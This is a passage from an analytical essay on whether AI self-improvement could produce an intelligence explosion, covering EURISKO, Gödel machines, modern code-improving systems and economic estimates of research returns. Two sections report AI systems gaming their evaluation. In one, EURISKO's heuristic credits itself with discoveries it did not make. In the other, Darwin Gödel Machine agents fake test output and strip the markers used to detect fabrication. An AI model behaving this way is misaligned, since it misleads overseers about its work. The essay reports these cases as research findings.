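Other critics see the singularity as a religious idea. In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (2010), Robert Geraci argued that Jewish and Christian beliefs about the apocalypse underlie the popular expectations that computers will become transcendently intelligent and that people will upload their minds into them. He found these expectations in sources as varied as *Rolling Stone* and US government reports.

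In a chapter of *Singularity Hypotheses* (edited by Eden, Moor and colleagues, 2012), the philosopher Diane Proudfoot considered whether software immortality is science or faith. Dreyfus thought that people excited about the singularity were hoping to escape ageing and death. But the argument that AI will speed up AI research does not depend on uploading or immortality.

Bringsjord and Bringsjord (2011), in *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic*, conclude that believers in the singularity are fideists, people who believe on faith. They apply a framework for classifying the grounds for belief in things that are weighty and unseen, and find neither rationalist support, meaning a sound argument from accepted premises, nor empiricist support, meaning evidence from observation. The 2012 version, written with Paul Bello, adds that this does not mean the singularity won't happen.

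They also hold that version to a high standard. Chalmers's first premise is that there will be human-level AI, and they object that this is not certain, because human minds might be more powerful than any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. That is possible, but hardly any forecast is certain in this sense, and it is not fideism to take an umbrella because of a weather forecast. Vinge replied that pure rationalism is not much use outside mathematics, and that people planning for the future have to consider various scenarios and watch for signs of each.

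In his commentary on Chalmers, Selmer Bringsjord argued that a machine limited to Turing's model could never create one that goes beyond it, and that AI could therefore never reach superintelligence. Chalmers answered that minds within Turing's model could range from mice to Einstein, and that nobody has shown that people are near the top of that range. Machines could therefore become far more intelligent than people without going beyond the model.

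The complaint about missing evidence was fairer in 2011 than it is now, because researchers have since estimated r from historical data. The estimates are disputed, but they are still evidence.

A claim can resemble prophecy and still be true. People told stories about human flight for thousands of years before anyone built an aeroplane. Explaining why people would like a claim to be true also leaves open whether it is.

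The likeness can show that an idea's popularity is poor evidence for it. If people tend to expect a world-changing event in their own lifetimes whether or not one is coming, then widespread belief in the singularity should not make you more confident in it. Widespread disbelief is also poor evidence against it if people like to think that human minds are special.

The comparison with prophecy can also help critics find gaps in an account of the singularity. Prophecies tend to describe the end in detail but barely describe the steps towards it. A description of the singularity has the same fault if it covers the defeat of death but not how one system would produce a better one. Chan and colleagues' calculation avoids this fault because it consists almost entirely of the intermediate steps.

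### Predicting an outcome without its details

The demand for a mechanism can go too far, because people often have good reason to expect an outcome without knowing how it will come about. An amateur who can't predict any of Deep Blue's moves can still predict that it will win. Long before anyone knew about genes, farmers bred cows that gave more milk by repeatedly breeding from the best animals.

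Eden and colleagues describe an argument of this kind, the "Argument from Acceleration". Its first premises are that technological progress has long been accelerating and that there are good reasons to expect this to continue for at least several more decades. The argument doesn't require anyone to describe the technologies in advance. For decades, people used Moore's law to make good predictions about chips they could not have designed.

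But these arguments also need support. The prediction about Deep Blue relies on its record against strong players. Extending a trend beyond the data requires a reason to think it will continue, as von Foerster's population curve shows. Selective breeding works only if animals differ and breeders can reliably choose among them, and even then it has not produced a cow that gives a thousand times as much milk.

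AI companies rely on selection too when they test changes to their software, so they can expect improvement without knowing which changes will bring it. Proponents can't reasonably be asked to describe future discoveries, but they can be asked why there should be enough good changes left to find and why automated researchers would be able to recognise them. Selection is a good reason to expect AI software to keep improving, but the claim that improvement would keep getting faster also needs evidence about how quickly good changes become harder to find.

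## How a system could come to be able to improve itself

Arguments for an intelligence explosion usually begin with a system that can already improve itself. Good's machine and Yudkowsky's seed AI both have this ability by definition, which leaves open how a system would acquire it in the first place. The ability has at least five parts, and a system can have some of them without the others:

1. It needs access to whatever limits its performance, which might be its code, its training data or the design of its successor.
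2. It has to propose changes that have a reasonable chance of helping.
3. It has to test those changes.
4. It has to judge whether the result is better overall, and not just better at the test.
5. It has to choose what to work on next.

Being able to rewrite its own code does not by itself enable a system to improve itself. In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy gives the example of computer viruses that rewrite their own code to hide from detection software. The code looks different each time, but the underlying algorithm stays the same.

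Yampolskiy's other example comes closer to self-improvement. Some compilers can make a program faster without changing what it does, and a programmer can run such a compiler on its own source code. He suggests it might become 20% more efficient the first time and 3% the second, and would stop improving after a few more rounds. The compiler has full access to its own code, and its speed is easy to measure. But it can make only the kinds of change its programmers built into it, and it soon uses them up.

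### EURISKO and its heuristics

*EURISKO*, a 1983 paper by the Stanford computer scientist Douglas Lenat, describes a program meant to discover its own heuristics, or rules of thumb. The program grew out of an earlier one called AM, which explored mathematics by altering the short pieces of code that defined its concepts. For example, AM could take the definition of a set of sets, replace "set" with "list", and then look for examples of the new concept. It used heuristics to choose which changes to try.

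In *Discovery Systems* (1987), Haase recalled that AM seemed to bring "the dream of super-intelligent machines to our doorstep", but no automated super-mathematicians appeared. AM could not find new heuristics for the new fields it opened up, and in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown thought this was what ultimately limited it.

The obvious remedy was to let the heuristics work on one another, but the results were repeatedly terrible. Each heuristic had a condition and an action, either of which could be more than a page of code, and a small change to that much code usually breaks it. Lenat gradually split the heuristics into dozens of labelled parts, each with one known job, until the average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to 3. Changes to these short pieces often produced rules that made sense. EURISKO's ability to propose good changes therefore depended heavily on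 how people had written the heuristics, and finding a good way to write them took about six years.

EURISKO could then do something that deserves to be called improving the improver. One of its heuristics had succeeded many times, and it had a rule that successful things are worth generalising, so it replaced "and" with "or" in the heuristic's conditions. The new version's conditions were met much more often, but it was relevant no more often than before. EURISKO deleted it and wrote several rules that would have prevented the mistake, such as never replacing "and" with "or" in a heuristic's conditions. Most of these rules were likely to be too sweeping, so EURISKO followed each one only some of the time and recorded how well each one worked. Two of them, one in a modified form, became permanent.

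The program's best-known success was in a war game in which players spend a trillion credits designing a fleet of spaceships, under more than a hundred pages of rules. EURISKO simulated battles, compared each winning fleet with the loser and turned the differences into design rules. It started with twenty large ships and ended with 96, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. This fleet won the national tournament in 1981. The organisers changed the rules, and EURISKO won again in 1982 with a different fleet.

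Many of EURISKO's discoveries were loopholes. Under the rules, a hit on a ship's crew cut the number of people on board to the next lower power of ten. EURISKO designed ships that needed a crew of 99 and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100 people, still enough to run the ship.

Lenat did much of the judging himself. The search took 1,300 hours of computer time, and about every 12 hours he went through the results, removing heuristics he thought were wrong and rewarding those he liked. He gave himself 60% of the credit for the victory and EURISKO 40%, and thought neither could have won alone.

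EURISKO did less well when it worked on itself. Lenat had written its main control loop in a form that the program could modify, but its modifications always caused bugs. In other parts of its code, it tried replacing a slow equality test with a faster, stricter one. Most of these replacements were bugs too, although a few helped. In mathematics, it produced 11 valuable heuristics in about 500 hours of running, but none was a powerful new heuristic specific to the field.

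One of the first new heuristics in Lenat's program quickly reached a score of 999 out of 1,000 by taking credit for discoveries it had not made. Lenat could not see what was so good about it until he watched it run and found that it added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program made a valuable conjecture. The rules had access to all the code and could have altered any ordinary safeguard, so he eventually put a small amount of code where the rest of the program could not change it.

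Lenat then moved on to Cyc, a project to build a huge store of common-sense knowledge. In *CYC*, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) said that work on machine learning and automatic programming, including Lenat's own, had convinced them that such systems were hard to scale up without a large base of real-world knowledge. They argued that people learn new things mostly by comparing them with what they already know, so a program that knows very little has trouble learning more. This diagnosis is plausible, although the 1983 paper had put more weight on finding the right way to write down the rules.

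### Changes that come with a proof

EURISKO often made harmful changes. In 2003 the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a design that would avoid this by requiring a proof before each change. His Gödel machine starts with a program for its ordinary work, a formal description of its hardware, surroundings and goal, and a procedure that searches for proofs. It can rewrite any part of its software, including the proof searcher, but only after proving that switching to the new program now would serve its goal better than continuing to search.

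The proof has to account for everything the new program would do later, including further rewriting, so a change that brought a quick gain but ruled out better changes would fail. In principle, this single test lets the Gödel machine handle most of the five parts of self-improvement.

In practice, a Gödel machine might wait for ever. Yampolskiy groups it with brute-force searches through possible programs, which are optimal in theory but need far too much computation. He also mentions Rice's theorem, under which no general procedure can determine, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given interesting property. This is less of an obstacle than it sounds, because a Gödel machine can ignore the programs it can't prove anything about and wait for one that it can.

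Very few useful changes to AI come with proofs. A machine might be able to prove that one sorting routine gives the same answers as another in less time. But whether a new training method will produce a better language model depends on billions of words of text and on what people will ask the model to do, and nobody knows how to turn all that into axioms. So engineers train a small model with the new method and see how it scores.

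Löb's theorem adds a difficulty that faster computers would not remove. Suppose a machine acts only if it has proved, in some formal system T, that the action is good, and it is designing a successor that follows the same rule. It can't check all the successor's actions in advance, because a better machine is meant to find actions its predecessor could not. It would therefore need to prove in general terms that the successor will act only on what it has proved in T, that whatever T proves is true, and that the successor's actions will therefore be good.

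A consistent formal system T that is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic cannot prove that everything it proves is true. By Löb's theorem, if T can prove "if T proves P, then P is true", then T can prove P itself. Let P be "0 = 1". If T could prove that everything it proves is true, it could prove "if T proves that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". By the theorem, it could then prove that 0 = 1, so it would be inconsistent.

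In 2013, Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff worked out what this means for self-modifying AI. A machine that uses T can approve a successor that uses a weaker system, because T can prove that the weaker system is reliable. But that successor can approve only a machine with a still weaker system, so each generation can prove less than the one before. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found several partial solutions but no fully satisfactory one.

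The problem matters most to people who want a guarantee that a system will keep its goals as it rewrites itself. It is only weak evidence that self-improvement is impossible. Evolution produced more capable organisms without any proof that a change would help, and AI companies replace their models every few months based on test results.

Yampolskiy describes a related puzzle called the procrastination paradox. If making a change tomorrow is as good as making it today, a machine may put it off every day and never make it. But even a small disadvantage to waiting would give the machine a reason to act now, and for a company with competitors the disadvantage is large.

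### Language models that rewrite programs

A system that can't prove a change will improve it has to try the change and see what happens. EURISKO did this, but its changes came from a stock of simple operations on code, such as removing a condition. Language models can read a program, guess what is wrong with it and write a new version. Researchers have built several systems that use this ability.

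In 2023 Eric Zelikman and colleagues published the Self-Taught Optimizer, or STOP. They began with a short program, the improver, that takes some code and a way of scoring it, prompts a language model for better versions and returns the one with the highest score. Then they ran the improver on its own code, scoring each version by how well it improved other programs.

STOP is a program that uses a language model to improve code, including its own. With GPT-4, it got better over several rounds as the model suggested well-known search strategies, such as keeping a population of candidate programs and combining the best. The same procedure made it worse with the weaker GPT-3.5, so the difference came from the model. A loop like this needs a model whose suggestions are good enough to start with, and STOP could not improve the model itself.

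The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues described in 2025, is named after Schmidhuber's design but replaces the proofs with tests. It keeps a collection of coding agents, each consisting of a language model with its tools and instructions. In each round, it picks an agent, has the agent propose and make a change to its own code, and tests the result on programming problems. New versions that still work join the collection, even if they score lower than their parents, because a poor version sometimes leads to a good one.

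On SWE-bench, a set of real bugs and requests from software projects, the best agent's score rose from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The changes were mostly improvements to the agent's tools, such as better ways to edit files and a step that compared several attempted solutions. The gains were smaller when the researchers had the original agent make all the changes, which suggests that the later agents had become better at improving agents. Being good at fixing code helps with this because the agents are themselves code.

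The agents also produced false records. One wrote what looked like the output of a test it had not run, and later treated this as evidence that its code worked. The researchers then rewarded agents for avoiding such fabrications, and one agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the researchers used to detect them. It exploited its ability to change how it was scored, as EURISKO's self-crediting heuristic had done four decades earlier.

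Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, also from 2025, works on any code people give it, as long as they also supply a program to score the results. Its language models propose changes, the scoring program ranks them, and the models then build on the best versions. AlphaEvolve found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres, which recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources worldwide. It also found a way to speed up by 23% an operation used to train Gemini, the family of models it runs on. This cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

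AlphaEvolve is therefore part of a real but weak feedback loop. Judging from the figures, the operation took up only about a twentieth of the training time, so even a version that took no time would have saved only about 5%. Halving the training time would take 69 successive cuts of 1%, each requiring a new discovery.

| System | What it changed | What decided whether a change was good | What stayed fixed |
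|---|---|---|---|
| STOP | The program that asks a model for better code | Scores on tasks chosen by the researchers | The model's weights and the scoring |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | A coding agent's tools and instructions | Programming benchmarks | The model's weights, the benchmarks and the rule for picking which agent to change |
| AlphaEvolve | Algorithms, scheduling rules and code used in training | A scoring program supplied by people | The weights of its models and the scoring program |

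The weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they hold most of a model's ability. Each of these systems improved the code and tools around the model instead. That can help a great deal, as the Darwin Gödel Machine's scores show, but how much depends on how far the old code and tools were limiting the model. Changing the weights means training the model again. AlphaEvolve comes closest to doing this, since its faster code helps to train later versions of Gemini, but people still decide what those versions should be like and when to train them.

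### An ability that came with training

In 2015 Yampolskiy wrote that nobody knew how intelligent a seed AI would have to be or how large a program it would need. He speculated that it would need roughly human intelligence, though he did not rule out less. He thought that if the smallest possible seed were very small, somebody might find it by brute force.

Developers trained large models to predict text, including a great deal of computer code, and then to follow instructions and solve problems. The resulting models could write and correct programs, which AI systems are partly made of. Developers did not have to start with a small program barely able to improve itself and let it grow. GPT-4 could improve the improver in STOP because OpenAI had trained it on more and better data, with more computing power, than GPT-3.5.

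This route also supplied much of what Lenat and colleagues thought was missing. They wanted a program that could learn by comparing new things with a large body of existing knowledge, which they expected to have to build piece by piece. Training on text gave language models a broad but unreliable version of that knowledge. A model trained on thousands of programs can propose a change because a similar one worked elsewhere, whereas EURISKO had to learn from its own mistakes that replacing "and" with "or" was a bad idea.

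The classic arguments did not explain how a machine could take the first step toward improving itself. People have partly supplied that step through ordinary engineering, so a defender of the singularity no longer needs to explain how a machine could take it alone. But training has supplied the five parts unevenly. Current models are good at proposing changes to code and running tests. They are weaker at judging results that no test covers and at choosing what to work on, the gaps that Salvaggio and the RAND report identified.

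Yampolskiy raises another possible obstacle, that a system may be too complex to understand itself. A squirrel can't understand how its own brain works. A more intelligent system may also be harder to understand, so a program that could analyse itself at first might lose that ability as it improved. This would be a serious problem for a seed AI that had to redesign itself line by line, but a smaller one for a model that helps to write training code, for the same reason that Aleksander's demand for complete self-knowledge now looks weak.

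### Whether a system can gain information from nothing

One objection to self-improvement is that a system can't get more out of itself than is already there. Yampolskiy reports a mathematical version by Mahoney, which measures the information in a program by the length of its shortest possible description. If a program writes its successor, the successor writes another, and so on, with no input from outside, then the first program and the instruction "repeat this a million times" completely describe the millionth program. Writing the number one million takes about 20 binary digits. The nth program therefore contains only about log n more information than the first.

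The proof is sound, but information in this sense is not the same as ability. The rules of chess fit on a few pages, and they determine whether every possible move is good or bad. By this measure, a table of the best move in every position would contain hardly more information than the rules. Yet someone with the table would play perfectly, while someone with only the rules would lose to most club players. Getting from the rules to good moves takes an enormous amount of computation, and some Go programs have become stronger than any person by playing against themselves. A closed system can therefore improve a great deal by working out the consequences of what it already has.

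Yampolskiy also offers an attempted proof that self-improvement is impossible, but it treats what a system can do now as the same as what it could do after a long period of work. The proof starts with a program that cannot solve a certain problem. If the program could rewrite itself into one that solves the problem, the rewriting would be part of a way of solving it, so the original program could solve the problem after all, which is a contradiction. By the same reasoning, nobody could learn calculus, because anyone able to learn it would already be able to do it.

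AI research, unlike Mahoney's isolated program, takes in information from outside. When a company tries a new training method, the result depends on facts that nobody knew beforehand, and a yes-or-no result can supply up to one bit of information. Twenty such results could match what Mahoney's program gains in a million generations. In EURISKO's search for new electronic devices, about one in every 500 plausible candidates was interesting. Picking one candidate out of 500 takes about nine bits, which came from the simulation and the expert who assessed the designs, not from the rules that proposed them.

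A system that runs experiments can learn from them only what the experimental set-up contains. Lenat pointed out that a program which learns from a simulation of Newton's physics might rediscover Newton's laws but would never discover Einstein's. Similarly, a model that trains only on mathematics problems with known answers can't learn from them what patients want from a doctor.

Research on AI software has an advantage here, because researchers can train a model and measure its performance directly instead of simulating the training. But full-sized experiments are expensive, so researchers usually try their ideas first on small models, which are a kind of simulation of large ones. Some methods that work well on small models fail on large ones, and an automated researcher that saw only small runs would miss these failures.

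### Whether it can measure its own improvement

A system that tries changes and keeps the good ones needs a way to measure which ones are good. Yampolskiy argues that hardly any change is purely an improvement, since a gain in one area usually comes with a loss in another. If one version of a program is better at chess and another is better at poker, somebody has to decide how much each game matters. A general system would also have to test intelligence above its own level, which he considers an unsolved problem.

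However, you can often test something better than yourself. A weak chess player can find out which of two programs is stronger by having them play each other a hundred times. Checking a solution is also usually easier than finding one. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications instead of 49, and anyone who can do algebra can confirm that it works. Much of AI research is also easy to check by computer, which is part of the case for automating it.

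Even where the score is easy to calculate, selection can be misleading. Suppose a system produces 80 new versions of itself, none better than the old one, and tests each on 200 tasks that every version has an even chance of completing. The best of the 80 will probably score 58% or 59% by luck alone. If the system keeps that version and repeats the process, it may record steady progress without making any. The remedy is to test the winner again on new tasks, which requires more computing power and a supply of such tasks.

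Some faults do not show up in the score. Yampolskiy compares them to mutations that build up over many generations. If each generation had a 1% chance of adding a serious fault that the tests missed, there would be a 63% chance of at least one such fault after 100 generations. This calculation assumes that nobody finds and removes the faults, but a fault in the part of the system that evaluates new versions could make later faults harder to find.

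This makes it important to decide which parts of itself a system may change. Yampolskiy asks whether some parts, such as the goals and the code that checks new versions, would have to stay the same in every generation, like stretches of DNA that hardly differ between related species. In practice, it seems so far that they would. Lenat had to protect some of EURISKO's code from its own heuristics, and the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents interfered with a measure they had access to.

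A fixed test eventually stops being useful, because once every new version completes all the tasks, the scores can't show which version is best. In a game such as checkers, which programmers have solved, there is then nothing left to improve. In AI research there is plenty left, but somebody has to write a harder test, which requires judging what the system should be able to do next. At the moment, people supply most of that judgement. If a system wrote its own tests, it might write ones that it found easy.

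The objection about measurement is therefore weak for work such as speeding up code and stronger for the choice of research direction. You can find out in an afternoon whether a program runs faster, but it may take a year or more to learn whether a new approach to training was worth pursuing. Even then, it is hard to know what the alternatives would have achieved. An AI system learning to choose research directions would have very few results to learn from.

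## Whether each improvement makes the next one harder to find

A system that can improve itself may run out of improvements, as Yampolskiy's imaginary compiler did after a few rounds. There is far more left to find in AI research, but people tend to find the easy things first, which leaves the harder problems for later. Progress speeds up only if the research workforce grows fast enough to make up for the extra difficulty.

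### Crowding and fishing out

Economists usually describe this with a model that Charles Jones published in 1995. With A for algorithmic efficiency and E for research effort, it is

growth rate of A = θ × E^λ / A^β

where θ is a constant. Chan and colleagues' equation is a version of this one.

The exponent λ measures how much research speeds up when more people do it at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, doubling the pace takes four times as many researchers, because they duplicate one another's work and have to coordinate.

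The exponent β describes how past success affects further progress. If β is 1, then once efficiency has doubled, the same researchers can produce only half the percentage growth they did before. If β is 0, past success makes no difference. A negative β means that discoveries make later ones easier, as a good new tool might. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) uses "fishing out" for discoveries becoming harder to find, and "stepping on toes" for researchers duplicating each other's work.

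The returns to research, r, are λ divided by β. Both crowding and fishing out lower r.

### Falling research productivity

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) put the same idea more simply in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*. Economic growth equals research productivity multiplied by the number of researchers, and they found that productivity has been falling while the number of researchers has been rising. Their best-known example is Moore's law, which is the source of the eighteenfold rise in research effort that Thorstad cites. Each researcher came to contribute less than an eighteenth as much to the growth in chip density as in the early 1970s.

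But r can stay above 1 even as research productivity falls. Over the same period, chip density doubled about 21 times while the number of researchers doubled just over four times, which gives an r of about 5. This estimate is crude and ignores the growing amounts of capital that chipmakers also needed. So a feedback loop can still accelerate even when ideas for better chips get much harder to find.

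The US economy as a whole looks much less promising. Between 1948 and 2014, research effort grew by 5.15% a year, while total factor productivity, which measures how much an economy produces from given amounts of labour and capital, grew by 1.41% a year. Over the whole period, research effort rose nearly thirtyfold and productivity rose 2.5-fold. Bloom and colleagues' central estimate implies an r of about 0.32. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, fitted a more elaborate model to the same data and got about 0.25. If AI research were like research in general, any burst of progress from automating it would fade.

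However, Erdil and colleagues found only weak evidence in these data that research caused the growth at all. Research effort and productivity rose together so steadily that the 66 yearly observations contain about as much information on λ and β separately as three independent ones would. They could not rule out a λ of zero, which would mean that extra researchers made no difference. Research presumably does make a difference, but the figure for r is trustworthy only if there are other grounds for believing that.

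There is also evidence against fishing out. *Measuring the "Ideas" Production Function* uses patents that the US patent office granted to foreign organisations, and finds that a country's research productivity rises in proportion to the stock of ideas already discovered. In Jones's model, that would make β zero. Patents are an awkward measure, though, because a change in the law can alter how many people file without affecting how much they discover.

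### What different values of r would do

Suppose AI does all the research, on hardware that stays the same. By the definition of r, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. Each doubling also lets the hardware run twice as many AI researchers, so the next doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long.

Here is what that means if the first doubling takes six months, which is roughly Eth and Davidson's estimate of the current pace:

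| r | Each doubling takes | Ten doublings take | The series ends after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 35% longer than the last | 27 years | It never ends |
| 1 | The same time as the last | 5 years | It never ends |
| 1.2 | 11% less time than the last | 38 months | 55 months |
| 2 | 29% less time than the last | 19.8 months | 20.5 months |

Ten doublings would make the software about a thousand times as efficient. That would take decades at r = 0.7 and about three years at r = 1.2. Estimates of r differ by much more than the gap between those two values, so they aren't yet much use for predicting the pace of improvement.

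The table's figures also hold only if doubling efficiency gives a company twice as many AI researchers, each as good as before, and twice as many researchers do twice as much useful work (λ = 1). If λ were 0.5 and r still 1.2, each doubling would take only 6% less time than the last, and the series would end after 107 months instead of 55. The figures also require r to stay the same as the software improves, which can't continue forever if there is a limit to how good software can get.

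The researchers also need enough computing power for their experiments. Extra labour might make up for a shortage, but two versions of the model in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) produced conflicting results on whether it would.

Finally, the table assumes that every discovery is put to use immediately, and Ord shows how much this assumption matters. For capability to reach infinity on a fixed date, the loop has to repeat infinitely many times before then, so its generation time has to shrink towards zero. If there is a minimum generation time, however short, capability stays finite on every date, no matter how much each generation improves on the last.

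At r = 1.2, the seventh doubling would take three months, about as long as Forethought allows for training a new model. If every improvement had to wait for a new model, this simple pattern of shorter and shorter doublings could not continue much beyond that point, a little over two years after it began. Progress could still speed up if each new model brought a bigger gain than the last. Ord concludes that strong feedback by default produces growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity. This seems right to me, and it only slightly weakens the argument for an intelligence explosion.

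Ord also points out that this kind of model describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour, not in intelligence. A company could also try to make each copy cleverer, so he treats the model as something like a lower bound. (He uses the letter r for the exponent 1 + λ − β, which also has its threshold at 1.)

### Estimates of r for software

The best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers measure how much each new version improves its playing strength. Erdil and colleagues converted these gains into the computing power they save, which produced 255 measurements between 2013 and 2024. They measured research effort by the number of tests the project ran each day on proposed changes. They estimate r at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. This is below the threshold of 1, but not by enough to rule out a value above it.

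A cruder method is to divide one growth rate by the other. Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year and the number of tests by 23%, which gives an r of 2.4. This method works well when both have been growing exponentially for a long time, but here it overestimates r almost threefold. I used the same method to get my figure of 5 for chips.

For other kinds of software, Erdil and colleagues had far less to work with:

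| Field | Efficiency doubled every | Median estimate of r | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 9 months | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 11 months | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| SAT solvers (which check whether logical conditions can all be true together) | 2 years | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan within fixed limits) | 6.3 years | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |

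All four medians are above 1, which mildly supports the case for acceleration. But each estimate uses just one average growth rate and a count of the people who published on the subject. Erdil and colleagues derived the two-year figure for SAT solvers by combining the two-year doubling in Moore's law with a remark in another paper's abstract that better algorithms had mattered at least as much as better hardware.

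With so little data, the starting assumptions matter a lot. The separate estimates of λ are especially uncertain. For computer vision, the 90% range runs from 0.29 to 6.0, so I would not put much weight on any calculation that needs a precise value, including Chan and colleagues' 1.40.

Some problems would remain even with better data. Researchers borrow ideas and tools from other fields, so a count of one field's authors misses part of the effort. People also join a field because it looks promising, which makes it hard to tell whether the extra researchers caused the progress or were attracted by it. The estimates also have the mismatch that Chan and colleagues noted. The computer vision figure measures the cost of training a system, and the reinforcement learning figure measures how much experience a system needs, but neither measures the cost of running one.

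In *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, Epoch AI gives the most weight to Stockfish, which has the best data. Epoch AI concludes that r is very plausibly above 1, but that the data are not strong evidence for an explosion driven by software alone.

Eth and Davidson, who are more confident that r is above 1, draw heavily on Epoch AI's estimates, and so does *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*. Three publications therefore rely largely on one small set of data, so they are not three separate pieces of evidence.

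Davidson and Houlden put the chance that progress would accelerate at about 60%. This follows almost entirely from the range they chose for r. If you spread the probability evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.4 to 3.6, 58% of it lies above 1. If they had started the range at 0.2, the chance would have been 44%. The 60% is a reasonable summary of what they believe, but the simulation adds no evidence for it.

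There may also be a selection effect, because estimates of r tend to come from fields known for rapid progress, and a future approach to AI might not improve as quickly. Eth and Davidson cite a survey of algorithms of every kind over several decades. On very large problems, about a quarter of the families of algorithms doubled in efficiency in less than a year on average, but close to half barely improved. Language models have clearly improved quickly so far. Epoch AI estimates that their training efficiency doubled about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a range of 5 to 14 months.

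### The strength of the loop in 2026

The value of r decides the matter by itself only if AI does all the research. While people still do much of it, better models speed up only part of the work. Cunningham and colleagues give a condition for self-sustaining acceleration that covers this case too:

return to research × response of research to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1

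All three terms are elasticities. The first is r, the return to research, where research effort now includes computing power as well as staff. The other two measure how much research increases as models improve and how much models improve as training becomes more efficient. In the worked series above, doubling efficiency always doubled the amount of research, so the product of these two terms was 1 and the outcome depended only on r.

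Cunningham and colleagues use a value of 1 for the return to research. They assume that algorithmic efficiency has been tripling each year and that research inputs have been growing at about the same rate.

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score for a model's capability. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. Across past models, doubling the training computation added about 4.5 points. If more efficient algorithms help as much as more computing power does, each extra point takes roughly 15% more efficiency. If the return to research is 1, each one-point gain also means that about 15% more research effort is needed to keep efficiency growing at the same percentage rate. Self-improvement therefore accelerates only if models that are one point better raise research productivity by at least 15%.

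Their rough estimate of the actual figure is 9%. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than that model, and engineers at Anthropic have since reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive. Spread evenly over the 16 points, a fourfold gain compounds at 9% a point.

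The difference between 9% and 15% compounds. Over 15 points, research productivity would grow by a factor of about 3.6 at 9% a point and about 8.1 at 15%. A 1% gain in efficiency currently brings slightly less than 0.6% more research, and it would have to bring 1%.

There are good reasons to think that 9% is too high. The engineers were judging their own productivity, and Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely an overestimate. It also applies to tasks that people do, which are only one input to research. A company whose engineers work four times as fast does not get four times as much research done if its experiments take as long as before. (The survey was also about a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, so the 16 points may not be quite the right number to divide by.)

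However, 9% is an average over more than a year, and the benefit of each point has probably been rising. If it rose steadily from zero and produced a fourfold gain in total, the last point was worth about 18%, which is above the threshold. If the true gain was only twofold, the last point was worth about 8%. I don't think we can tell from the average which side of the threshold the most recent models are on.

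The threshold itself is just as uncertain. It depends on how fast algorithms have been improving, and Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates. If everything else in their calculation stays the same, the required gain changes like this:

| Yearly improvement in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Gain in research needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3 times | 1.0 | 15% |
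| 3.5 times | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10 times | 2.1 | 7% |

The lowest figure is for the largest models and covers only pretraining, the main stage in which a model learns from data. The highest is a 2026 estimate that covers every stage of training. Under that estimate, a gain of 9% per point would be enough for acceleration.

But research inputs may have grown faster than the calculation assumes, which would push the threshold back up. The return to research also comes from dividing one growth rate by another, the method that produced such a large error for Stockfish. An error of the same size here would raise the threshold to about 45%.

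Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a company's accounts can also be used to estimate how research responds to capability. If a company spends its research budget sensibly, the share it spends on running AI researchers indicates how much more research it would get from 1% more AI labour. Older data suggest that one extra point of capability is worth between 15% and 30% more AI labour. At 30%, a company would have to spend about half its research budget on running AI to reach the threshold. At 15%, even the whole budget would not quite be enough.

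Nobody outside the companies knows the real share. Cunningham and colleagues think it is probably still low, but it may be rising quickly. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models internally had grown a hundredfold in six months.

Their main calculation also leaves out the effect that Eth and Davidson's model relies on, which is that lower running costs let a company run more copies of its AI. In a fuller version of the model, Cunningham and colleagues show that including this effect could be enough when better AI models alone are not.

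### Narrow progress and growth spurts

If the loop does pass the threshold, the only ability it needs to improve is finding better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues call this a narrow capability, in contrast to the broad capabilities that make AI useful in the rest of the economy. Chalmers raised the same issue when he asked which other abilities would rise along with the one that explodes.

Narrow capability could accelerate while broad capability improves much less. If the first doubling of efficiency makes AI 50% more useful in the wider economy, the next 25%, the next 12.5%, and so on, AI never becomes more than about 2.4 times as useful as it was at the start, however fast the doublings come. These numbers are illustrative, but the pattern is plausible. AI may improve rapidly at speeding up code and at much of mathematics, where a computer can check the results, and more slowly where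 good data are scarce or success is hard to judge.

Faster progress in one narrow area could also speed up progress in others. An AI system used only to raise a benchmark score might discover a way to learn from far fewer examples, which would help with almost everything. Whether progress spreads this way depends on what the research happens to find.

The acceleration could also be temporary, if AI used up the improvements it is good at finding. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as in reducing the cost of running a model, and least in designing new kinds of model.

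An experiment by METR offers a little direct evidence that each improvement makes the next one harder to find. AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model called NanoGPT. They found the first improvements cheaply, but got almost nothing more after spending a few thousand dollars. Returns fell much more slowly for human contributors. The agents' results come from a single run, and later models may do better.

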